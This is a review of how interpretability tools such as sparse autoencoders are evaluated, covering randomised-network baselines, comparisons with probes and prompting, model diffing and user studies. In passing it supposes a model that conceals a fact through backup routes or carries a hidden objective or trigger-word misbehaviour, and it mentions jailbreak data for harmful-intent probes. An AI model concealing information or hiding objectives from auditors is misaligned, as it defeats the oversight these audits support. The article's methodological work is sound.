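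For the largest model, the interpretability scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Training made a more visible difference in the smallest models. The control shows that the score distinguishes structured input from noise, but in a large model it isn't a reliable indicator of learned computation.

The features themselves differed between the trained and untrained models. In an untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature was active on the word "trainers" whether the passage was about tennis coaches, training equipment or running shoes. A feature from the trained model was active on phrases about economic development. Heap and colleagues measured this difference using the entropy of each feature's activity across different words, which is low if a feature responds to a single word. The entropy stayed low in random models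 but rose from layer to layer in trained models, where some features covered many words and still matched their descriptions.

So the experiment is evidence against relying on the average score, not against SAEs themselves, and Heap and colleagues explicitly leave open that SAEs capture more from trained models. They also mention earlier work on chess-playing models, in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. But if a developer reports that most of an SAE's features are interpretable, the same might be true of an SAE fitted to an untrained model.

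### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Another kind of null keeps the trained language model and randomises part of the tool. An SAE's encoder determines which features are active, and its decoder holds each feature's direction in activation space. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. One had a decoder frozen at random directions, and another had a frozen random encoder. In the third, called soft-frozen, each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

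The main experiments used Gemma-2-2B, an openly available language model from Google. On four standard measures, the restricted versions came close to full training:

| Measure | What a high score means | Restricted SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | The features rebuild the activations accurately | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | Descriptions predict when features are active | 0.87 | 0.90 |
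| Sparse probing | Single features match known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | Changing features makes a precise change to the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The restricted SAEs were only partly random, because in each version the part that wasn't frozen could still learn from the trained model's activations. Even the soft-frozen decoder, which matched full training on interpretability, had considerable room to learn. Its cosine similarity limit of 0.8 allowed each direction to turn by up to about 37 degrees, which is a lot in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. The experiment therefore shows that good scores don't require freely learned directions, but not that a fully trained SAE has learned nothing more.

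In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data for which they knew the right answer. They created 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and mixed about 20 of them into each example. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained roughly two thirds of the variance but found almost none of the true directions. One of these, BatchTopK, recovered 3 out of 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%, so recovering them was possible. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the other three between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. This is a concern for alignment audits because a feature linked to a hidden objective may be active only rarely.

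### The dead salmon and the general test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran an analysis common at the time. The analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity appeared related to the emotions in the photographs. A scan contains so many small volumes of tissue that some will match any pattern by chance, and the analysis had not corrected for the number of comparisons.

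The paper recreates the effect with BERT, an early language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The researchers gave this network 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over the words in each. Several components of the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance. A standard correction for multiple comparisons should remove the correlations, but it doesn't help when a large, real effect would be just as large in a network that had learned nothing.

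The general remedy, a computational null, comes in several kinds. Each preserves some properties and destroys others, so the choice depends on the claim.

| Null | What researchers randomise | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full randomisation | All the weights | Does the result need any training at all? |
| Random layers on trained embeddings | All the weights except the word embeddings | Do the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
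| Local randomisation | One block of layers | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Random rotation | The orientation of the activations at one layer, with distances and angles unchanged | Is the result tied to particular neurons or directions? |
| Partly trained network | Nothing, since the weights come from an earlier point in training | When during training does the result appear? |
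| Shuffled labels | The labels the method has to predict | Would the method fit any labels at all? |

A randomisation test can be useless if its null doesn't suit the method. For example, a linear probe performs equally well on rotated activations, because training rotates its weights to match. Every linear probe would therefore fail a test that used a rotation null, however much the network had learned.

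Having chosen a null, researchers pick a score T that measures how well the explanation fits, such as the accuracy of a probe. They compute T for the trained network, then draw B null networks, apply exactly the same method to each and compute T again. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of null networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 100 null networks, of which 3 score at least as high as the trained one, p is (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.04. The added 1s count the trained network as one of the draws. If it were no different from the nulls, it would be equally likely to have any rank among the 101, so its chance of ranking first would be 1 in 101. The formula is valid for any number of null networks, but a small number limits how low p can go. With 20, the lowest possible p is 1/21, just under 0.05.

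The paper's appendix applies the test to three probing tasks, using 100 random networks for each, and the choice of baseline changes the result in all three. Probes for sentiment beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not significantly beat the randomised versions at any layer. BERT may still learn something about sentiment, since each probe had only 1,000 sentences and its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers. In the test for parts of speech, only the middle layers stood out from the random networks.

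The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model as it read their names. The word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location (an R² of 0.45), which is about 100 standard deviations better than guessing. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the embeddings, and the last of them did about 25 standard deviations better than the random layers. The trained model had therefore learned something about geography beyond its embeddings, but researchers who compared it only with guessing would have credited the layers with information that was already in the embeddings.

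Such tests take little compute for a probe or a saliency map, since researchers can often reuse the trained network's activations, but SAEs need more. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor to train each SAE, so 20 null networks of the same size would take about 240 hours for a single layer. That may be why SAE studies compare a few random versions instead of computing a p-value.

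*Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. An auditor looking for leads can reasonably skip the randomisation test and check the leads directly. The exemption doesn't cover a developer who later cites those leads as proof that the tool reveals what the model has learned to compute.

### Random networks have real structure

A random network is arguably not much like a dead salmon, because it processes its input and the result has real structure. Adebayo and colleagues cite work in which networks that start from random weights remove noise from a photograph after training on that photograph alone. Heap and colleagues give a simple argument for why random layers should preserve the features of a text. Suppose an input x is a mixture of a few active features z, so that x = Dz plus a little noise. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z plus noise.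 The same features are still active, but in new directions, where an SAE can find them again. On this view, an SAE trained on a random network describes it correctly.

That is probably right, but it concerns whether the description is true, whereas credit depends on what the tool adds. If a feature is active on the word "trainers" because the word "trainers" is in the text, an auditor who has the text doesn't need the feature. The trained network's contribution is its lead over the null, and *Dead Salmons* recommends reporting that lead. The sentiment and grammar results show that much of the information was there before the layer did any learned work. They aren't evidence that the layer lacks it.

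The objection is right that the comparison can be too harsh, because a trained model may depend heavily on something it inherited from the input. A model that misbehaves whenever a certain word appears in its input has a feature for that word at some layer, and so does a random network. The two features would get the same interpretability score, although only the trained model's feature matters for safety. To tell them apart, researchers have to suppress the feature and see whether the misbehaviour, which the random network lacks, disappears.

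### When several explanations fit

*Dead Salmons* calls a comparison with random networks "a low bar". Several incompatible explanations may all pass this comparison. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable, meaning that the available evidence is consistent with more than one answer.

The paper illustrates this with a network small enough to analyse completely. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either is 1, so the output always equals X. To find the responsible circuit, a researcher switches off everything outside a candidate circuit and checks whether the output is still correct. A alone, B alone, and A and B together all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, and since the two are interchangeable, no general rule can break it. All three candidates would easily beat a null network that ignored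 X.

More interventions can decide between the explanations in this case. If the researcher sets X to 0 and forces A to 1, the network outputs 1. The explanation that only B matters predicts 0, so it is wrong. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that only A matters in the same way, which leaves the circuit that includes both. Adding interventions of this kind can reduce the number of explanations that fit exactly but cannot increase it.

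The same ambiguity could mislead an auditor. Suppose A and B were two routes by which a model conceals a fact, and a tool reported only A. The report would be true and would pass a randomisation test, but if a developer disabled A, the model would still conceal the fact through B. Researchers have seen this kind of compensation, known as the hydra effect, in real language models. In large networks the backup routes may be active only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would expose them. *Dead Salmons* therefore recommends reporting every explanation that fits the evidence instead of choosing one.

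## Simpler methods as the baseline

A tool can pass every randomisation test and still give a result that a simpler method also gives with less effort. Researchers check for this by running both on the same task. Most of these comparisons involve sparse autoencoders, and the simpler method is usually a probe or a prompt.

### Detecting a concept chosen in advance

An ordinary probe can use every number in a network's activations, while an SAE probe uses only a few SAE features. Researchers hoped that restricting a probe to a few meaningful features would make it less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data, especially when examples are scarce or mislabelled.

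Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes with simpler classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They ran each text through Google's Gemma-2-9B and took the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word). For the SAE probes, they kept the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two answers. As baselines, they trained five standard classifiers on the raw activations, trying ten settings for each.

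Their main test simulates a practitioner who has the five standard methods and then adds SAE probes. For each task, the practitioner picks the method that scores best on validation data, and the researchers then score that method on separate test data. With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. An extra option can lower the score because a method sometimes does best on validation data by luck. SAE probes also brought no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

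Classifiers built on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features often did worse than logistic regression, one of five standard methods used for comparison, when the test texts differed from the training texts. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. On French translations it scored 0.64, because the feature wasn't active on the French phrase.

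In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure on a safety task, detecting users who want help with something harmful. They trained probes on harmful and harmless requests, some of which used jailbreaks (wordings designed to get past a model's refusals). They then tested the probes on different requests, new jailbreaks, and harmless uses of harmful text, such as a request to repeat it in capital letters. An ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999. Probes on a single SAE feature were clearly worse, and probes on several features did nearly perfectly on familiar data but worse on the new data.

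Part of the problem was that the SAE lost information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, its AUROC on the new data was 0.048 lower than when they trained it on the original activations. Training the SAE further on chat conversations only narrowed the gap to 0.039. After these and other groups' negative results, the team made SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as one of its tools.

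Later work has narrowed the gap but not closed it. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations whose true features are known, so the labels are certain. Ordinary probes reached an F1 score of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best SAE (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1). A new SAE design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beat older ones on a standard benchmark but did only slightly better on the 113 tasks. The benchmark gains are also hard to interpret, because Korznikov and colleagues got similar scores from SAEs with parts frozen at random values.

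An ordinary probe isn't always a safe baseline, though. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studies networks that represent more concepts than they have dimensions. In these networks, linear probes also fail on concept combinations that were absent from training.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on detection and steering. It tested two layers in each of two Gemma models, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from a public list of automatically written labels for SAE features, so every concept had a feature that supposedly represented it. A language model wrote passages expressing each concept, and the supervised methods were trained on 144 labelled examples per concept.

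One of those methods, difference in means, takes a single subtraction:

w = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

Researchers detect the concept by measuring how far a new activation points in the direction w, and they steer the model by adding a multiple of w to its activations.

For steering, a language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on fluency, relevance to the instruction and presence of the concept. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent, relevant reply that omitted the concept scored 0.

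| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |
| SAE feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The two SAE rows use the same autoencoders. Selecting the SAE feature with the same labelled examples used for the other methods closed about 90% of the detection gap to difference in means. Most of that gap therefore came from the published feature labels, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge often describe individual words and miss broader ideas. But counting words did almost as well as the improved SAE method without looking inside the model, so the result is weak evidence that the SAE's features are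 useful for detection.

Better selection didn't help with steering, where prompting was far more effective. That is unsurprising, because developers train chat models to follow instructions such as "mention baseball in every reply".

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench's results understate how well SAEs can steer models. They labelled features by matching them to the tags users put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, then kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering with these features scored almost as high as LoRA did on AxBench, but lower than prompting.

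The improvement in labelling looks real. The gap between SAE steering and prompting mostly disappeared on the rating that measures only whether the concept was present. The comparison with LoRA is weaker, because the LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on the original ones, which suggests that the new concepts were easier and that LoRA might have scored higher on them too.

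Steering can outperform prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained interventions on activations to imitate the effect of a prompt, and these beat prompting on two parts of AxBench. On the smaller model, however, the replies became noticeably less relevant to the question. These results provide little evidence about SAEs.

### What makes the comparison fair

An interpretability method and its baseline need access to the same evidence. An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the reason. The SAE probe in that study used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. When the researchers did the same with their own SAE probes, the share of datasets on which SAEs won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. Once the researchers added an ordinary probe that learned how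 much weight to give each token, the SAE share fell to 8.7%. Without that added baseline, they would have credited the autoencoder with the benefit of reading the whole prompt.

The Anthropic study did let its ordinary probe read the whole prompt, but by taking the maximum of each raw activation. Taking the maximum works well for SAE features, which stand for separate concepts, but poorly for raw activations. Using the same procedure for both methods can therefore be unfair, and Kantamneni and colleagues recommend putting equal effort into improving each. They had to apply this to their own work, and *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes the final results as "substantially more negative" than those they had first posted.

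Differences in tuning can also make a comparison unfair. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength for each concept from 14 options using half of 10 instructions, then scored the results on the other half. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions for each feature. Both studies used separate data for choosing and scoring, so neither simply reported the luckiest setting. Still, a finer search may itself improve a method's score, so a fair rerun would use the same search for every method.

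Equal compute is harder to define, because the methods use it at different times. Wu and colleagues estimate that each generated training example costs less than $0.00006, so the 144 examples for each concept cost less than one cent. Training an SAE costs far more but covers thousands of concepts at once. An auditor pays almost nothing if an SAE for the target model is available to download, but may have to pay for training if the model is new. The fair comparison depends on which situation the tool's users will be in.

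There may also be a simpler way to do the same internal analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons in a model's MLP layers (one of the two main kinds of layer in a language model) give as sparse a description as SAE features do, and then used the neurons to trace circuits. Since the neurons are already part of the model, they are a natural baseline for any study that credits an SAE with finding a circuit.

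Even a fair comparison can test the wrong thing. Sam Marks, one of the researchers behind Anthropic's auditing game, doubts that probing is a good test of SAEs. Marks argues that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better, because that depends on whether a few human concepts are enough for the task. A fairer test would let a person read the feature labels and exclude the irrelevant ones. A DeepMind researcher replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so a large performance gap on that task still counts against SAEs. Both points seem right. The probing results are strong evidence about which detector to deploy, but much weaker evidence about whether SAE features describe the model well.

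### Known and unknown concepts

In all these comparisons, someone names the concept first. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this explains the negative results. A probe needs labelled examples of a concept and a prompt needs its name, so neither can easily produce a list of concepts that nobody has thought of. An SAE produces such a list without labels. Its errors also matter less in discovery, because researchers can check a suggested concept directly against the data, after which they no longer need the SAE.

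Their best evidence comes from an earlier study, led by Movva, of what predicts outcomes such as a news headline's popularity. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the texts, kept the features that predicted the outcome and turned them into hypotheses. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than when the researchers prompted a language model, used topic models or followed the same procedure without the SAE. People also rated them more helpful. The study makes a proper comparison with simpler methods, but it concerns patterns in a collection of texts, not a model's hidden behaviour.

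SAEs have also exposed faults in training data. Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks separated their harmless requests from their harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data before training any probes, so the ordinary probe in their comparison had already benefited from the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a collection of human and AI writing, where the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They showed that logistic regression could reveal this too, by applying the trained classifier to 2.8 million tokens of other text and seeing that it responded most strongly to punctuation.

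However, they ran that check after learning from the SAE what to look for. It shows that the simpler method could have exposed the flaw, but not that someone using it would have noticed. Smith and colleagues thought they might have found their own flaw without an SAE, given more time, but weren't sure. To test discovery fairly, researchers would need to give the simpler method to people who don't know the answer.

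In another case, an SAE kept some of its advantage over the simpler method. One of its features was active on ungrammatical sentences that a standard dataset had labelled grammatical. Logistic regression also flagged such sentences, but the single feature was considerably more accurate on the examples that a panel of three language models judged mislabelled.

Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering unanticipated problems. Marks considers it more important to remove a known but unwanted influence when no labelled data isolates it. In one experiment, researchers used SAE features to stop a classifier of short biographies from relying on gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that this makes the experiment less impressive, but still expects the approach to matter where no such shortcut exists.

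### Model diffing

Model diffing means searching for systematic differences between two models, such as two versions of the same chatbot, without deciding beforehand what to look for, so it directly tests the claim that SAEs are good at discovery. Peng and colleagues cite an SAE method for this task among their positive examples. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares an adapted version of that method with a pipeline built from ordinary language models.

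Both pipelines start with the two models' replies to the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. The simple baseline has four steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads each pair of replies and lists the differences.
2. A clustering program groups similar differences.
3. Gemini summarises each group as one hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers".
4. The hypothesis goes to whichever model showed the behaviour more often. The researchers discard the group if that model accounts for less than 65% of it.

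The SAE pipeline runs the same prompts and replies through a separate reader model, Llama 3.3 70B, with an SAE attached. It selects the features that are active much more often on one model's replies than on the other's, and Gemini turns them into hypotheses. The SAE therefore never processes the activations of the models being compared. Both methods treat those models as black boxes, so the experiment compares two ways of analyzing text and can't show whether access to the models' internals would help.

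Kempf and colleagues took some care to be fair to the SAE method. They gave the reader model the user's prompt as well as the reply, because a reply like "Yes, you should do it" means little alone. They also raised the number of hypotheses it produced from 10 to 40 to match the baseline more closely.

A language model then judged every hypothesis on 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the behaviour appeared, and accuracy is the share of those on which it was stronger in the predicted model. Earlier work had combined the two in a measure equivalent to

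frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

This measure gives a score of 0.1 both to a hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right, and to one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time. Three other language models rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 on how interesting it was and on how abstract it was.

| Models compared | Both methods found | Only the simple baseline found | Only the SAE method found |
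|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B before and after training on risky financial advice | Harmful advice | Much shorter replies; invented facts | Promotion of aggressive growth strategies |
| Gemma 2 9B before and after training to assume that the user is a woman | Shorter and more repetitive replies | Invented facts | Patterns at the end of a text |
| Stable and preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | More tables and headings in the preview | Nothing notable | An explicit increase in mathematical notation |

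The methods were similar in accuracy, frequency and interest, but the baseline's hypotheses were consistently more abstract, with an average abstraction score of 4.17 in the Gemma experiment against 2.71 for the SAE method. For the Gemini models, the baseline's hypothesis was that the preview "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the SAE method's was that it used more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols that draw those tables. The SAE method also missed that Qwen's replies had shrunk from an average of about 496 tokens to 68, and the baseline missed nothing as obvious.

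The SAE method beat the baseline in some comparisons. Its hypotheses about the two Gemini versions were right 72.3% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for the baseline's. Its description of Qwen's harmful advice applied to 17.2% of prompts, compared with 3.4% for the baseline's blunter description, and the raters found the SAE description more interesting.

Usually, more of the baseline's hypotheses held up when checked against the data they came from. The choice of judge may partly explain this, because the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also listed the differences from which the baseline built its hypotheses. The scores also cover only the differences a method reported, so they don't measure how many it missed.

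In the Gemma experiment, both methods missed the one difference the researchers had planted. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring out an assumption about the user's gender. Even when the researchers sampled 200 replies per model to each of those 57 prompts, fewer than 7% made the assumption, with no significant difference between the models. Better-chosen prompts might have exposed the difference, and Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals plausibly could have too.

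SAE-like tools that do read both models' activations have a different weakness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that they can report a feature as new when further training has only changed the direction that represents it. The survey therefore advises treating a feature that seems to exist in only one model as a hypothesis that needs further testing.

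## User studies with a no-explanation group

Computer programs and language models did most of the scoring in the comparisons between sparse autoencoders and simpler methods. An explanation can do well on such tests without helping the person who reads it. Researchers measure that help directly with user studies, in which some participants get an explanation and others do the same task without one.

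The best-documented of these studies appeared between 2018 and 2022. They used image classifiers, small text classifiers and linear models, so their results cover older explanations of older models. Studies from 2023 to 2026 confirm some of those results and complicate others.

### Four tasks and their control groups

| Task | What participants do | What the control group sees |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predict the model's output for a new input | Other inputs with the model's outputs |
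| Counterfactual simulation | Predict how the output changes after an edit to the input | The original input, its output and the edited input |
| Decision with AI advice | Answer a question, using the model's prediction as advice | The question and the prediction, sometimes with the model's confidence |
| Fault-finding | Judge whether a model is fit for use | The model's predictions |

The two simulation tasks measure simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. Someone who understands why a model produces its outputs should be able to make these predictions, which are easy to mark right or wrong.

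In all four tasks the control group sees the model's outputs, like an auditor in a transcript-only baseline.

### Why unaided people are the wrong control

In one experiment, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews on their own were right 51.1% of the time, which is about chance. With an AI's predictions and explanations, people were right 74.6% of the time. This gain doesn't show that the explanations helped, because the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, and participants would have done better by copying every prediction and ignoring the explanations.

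*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists this experiment among eight from the research literature, on tasks from predicting loan defaults to estimating house prices. In all eight, people with AI help did worse than the AI alone. Researchers who compare them only with unaided people therefore credit the explanation with information that was already in the prediction. To separate the two, they need a group that sees the prediction without the explanation.

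*Beyond Predictions* (2025) included two groups without explanations in a classification task. Participants with no help averaged 0.780, and those who saw only the AI's decision averaged 0.790. Those who also read an explanation of the AI's confidence averaged 0.825, a gain of 4.5 points over no help and 3.5 over the decision alone. The choice of baseline matters more for a weaker explanation, which brought the average to 0.796. Its gain was 1.6 points over no help, which was not statistically significant, and 0.6 over the decision alone.

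Some studies use both a no-AI control and a no-explanation control. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports a study of 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online recruitment service, using five versions of a task about tutoring. One version had no AI, another showed only the AI's label, and the other three added written reasoning, highlighted passages or both. Researchers can measure what the AI contributes by comparing results with the no-AI version, and what the explanations contribute by comparing results with the label-only version.

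*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviews 97 user studies. It points out that if a study compares only different kinds of explanation, one will always score best, even if none improves on having no explanation. It recommends always including a group without explanations, and suggests random explanations as a further baseline when the aim is to compare techniques.

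### Predicting what a model will do

Before 2020, simulation tests often revealed the answer, because participants saw explanations of the inputs they were tested on, and many explanations state or imply the model's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided this by explaining one set of inputs and testing people on another. They also chose test inputs on which the model was wrong half the time, so that participants could not succeed by giving the true answer.

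The study tested five kinds of explanation. LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour around one input and lists the most important features. Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, that almost always leads to the same prediction. A third method makes small edits to the input until the prediction flips. The prototype method shows the most similar known example, and a composite combines all four.

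The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some of them worked with a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and others with one that predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The forward test had four steps:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions but no explanations.
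2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

In the counterfactual test, participants predicted the model's output on edited inputs, first without and then with an explanation of its output on the original inputs.

Without explanations, participants were right 62.7% of the time on film reviews and 70.7% on personal records. LIME raised accuracy on the records by 11.3 points, and prototypes raised it on the counterfactual test by 9.5 points. No other improvement was statistically significant. On the reviews, changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 3.8.

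Even the two successes are weak evidence. Hase and Bansal tested five methods on two types of data with two types of test, which makes 20 comparisons, and at the 5% significance level chance alone would produce about one success. Participants also saw the explanations only on their second attempt, so practice may account for part of any gain. A group that studied the examples twice without explanations would have shown how much. But the margins of error were around 10 points, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of 5 points.

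One of the test items shows how a true explanation can be useless for prediction. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor identified the word "bittersweet" as the reason. When the sentence was edited to replace "bittersweet" with "teary", among other changes, the model's rating switched to negative. Anchor's rule covers only sentences that contain "bittersweet", so it couldn't be used to predict what the model would do without the word. An auditor who wants to know whether removing a cue would change a model's behaviour has the same problem.

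Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions. The composite was among the highest rated, yet it raised accuracy on the personal records by only 0.3 points. User ratings are therefore a poor substitute for comparison with a no-explanation group.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes similar results from earlier research, in which heatmaps did not help people predict how a model would answer questions about images.

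### Transparent models and their mistakes

If simulatability is a good measure of understanding, people who can predict a model well should also notice when it makes a mistake. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model.

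Four groups of participants each saw a different version of the model, and a fifth group had no model. The model used either two or eight features of an apartment, and participants saw either the formula or only the prediction. For ordinary apartments, all four versions gave the same prediction, so any difference between those four groups came from the presentation.

In the first experiment, participants who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than those who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, although following them more closely would have made them more accurate. All four groups with a model priced ordinary apartments better than the group without one, and showing the formula did not improve pricing further. A study that compared only the transparent model with no model would have attributed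 to transparency a gain that also occurred with the black box.

The last apartments in the test were unusual. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who could not. The result replicated in a second experiment with 750 new participants and all prices divided by ten.

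The disadvantage of seeing the model's formula disappeared in the third experiment, where participants priced every apartment themselves before seeing the model's prediction. It returned in the fourth, which dropped that step, except among participants warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the details of the formula distracted people from the details of the apartment, and they recommend that users make their own prediction before looking at the model's. Auditors could take the same precaution with little effort by writing down their suspicions about a target model before they open an interpretability tool, which would also give them a record of what they had thought of without it.

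A person who predicts a model's outputs well can still be bad at catching its errors. A simulation test does not measure the ability to catch errors, which usually matters more for an audit.

### Advice with and without reasons

An explanation might help people decide when to trust an AI's advice, but only if they can gain something by sometimes rejecting it. In the eight experiments that Bansal and colleagues listed, the AI was so much better than the people that overruling it rarely helped. For their own study, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an average participant, so that each could correct the other.

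Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online, leaving about 100 in each condition after screening. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered reasoning questions from a law school admission test. The control group saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Bansal and colleagues consider this a stronger baseline than the prediction alone, because most models can supply a confidence score and it helps people decide when to be sceptical. Other groups also saw explanations, either highlighted words or short written arguments. For the reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and participants earned a bonus for exceeding 90%, so they could not earn it by copying the AI.

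| Beer reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People with the AI's prediction and confidence | 89% |
| The same, with the words behind the prediction highlighted | 88% |

People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not significantly improve their performance on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the law questions, arguments for the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, these arguments helped when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its errors there were easy to see. Poor explanations are probably not the whole reason, since phrases that a researcher picked by hand did no better than the automatic highlights. Still, on the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw the hand-picked phrases found the AI's assistance useful, compared with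 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

Explanations written by language models do not seem to have changed this. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 participants who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among those who read a neutral explanation and lower among those who read a persuasive one. The analysis was exploratory, but it is a reason for caution about activation verbalisers, whose descriptions are also fluent enough to persuade.

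In a larger review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Working together improved on that baseline when people alone outperformed the AI, but fell short of it when the AI was better. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), in which AI agents carry out the review and add new experiments as they appear, estimates the average shortfall at 0.35 standard deviations. The 95% intervals of the two estimates overlap, so it isn't clear that the shortfall has grown.

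Neither average isolates the effect of explanations, because the comparison is with the better partner working alone. But they suggest another control for audits, which is an AI agent working without the tool. If the agent finds more hidden behaviours than a human auditor finds with the tool, the human's uplift is weak evidence that the tool is worth using.

### When photographs beat the explanation

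Feature visualisations did better than no explanation but worse than a simpler alternative. They are synthetic images that show what a chosen part of an image classifier responds to. A program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make that part as active as possible. The images are often striking, and researchers have used them extensively to study how these classifiers work.

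Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether synthetic images help people predict a network's activations. Participants saw reference images for one feature map, a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different places, and then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. The references were either synthetic images or, as a baseline, the photographs from a standard collection that activated the feature map most.

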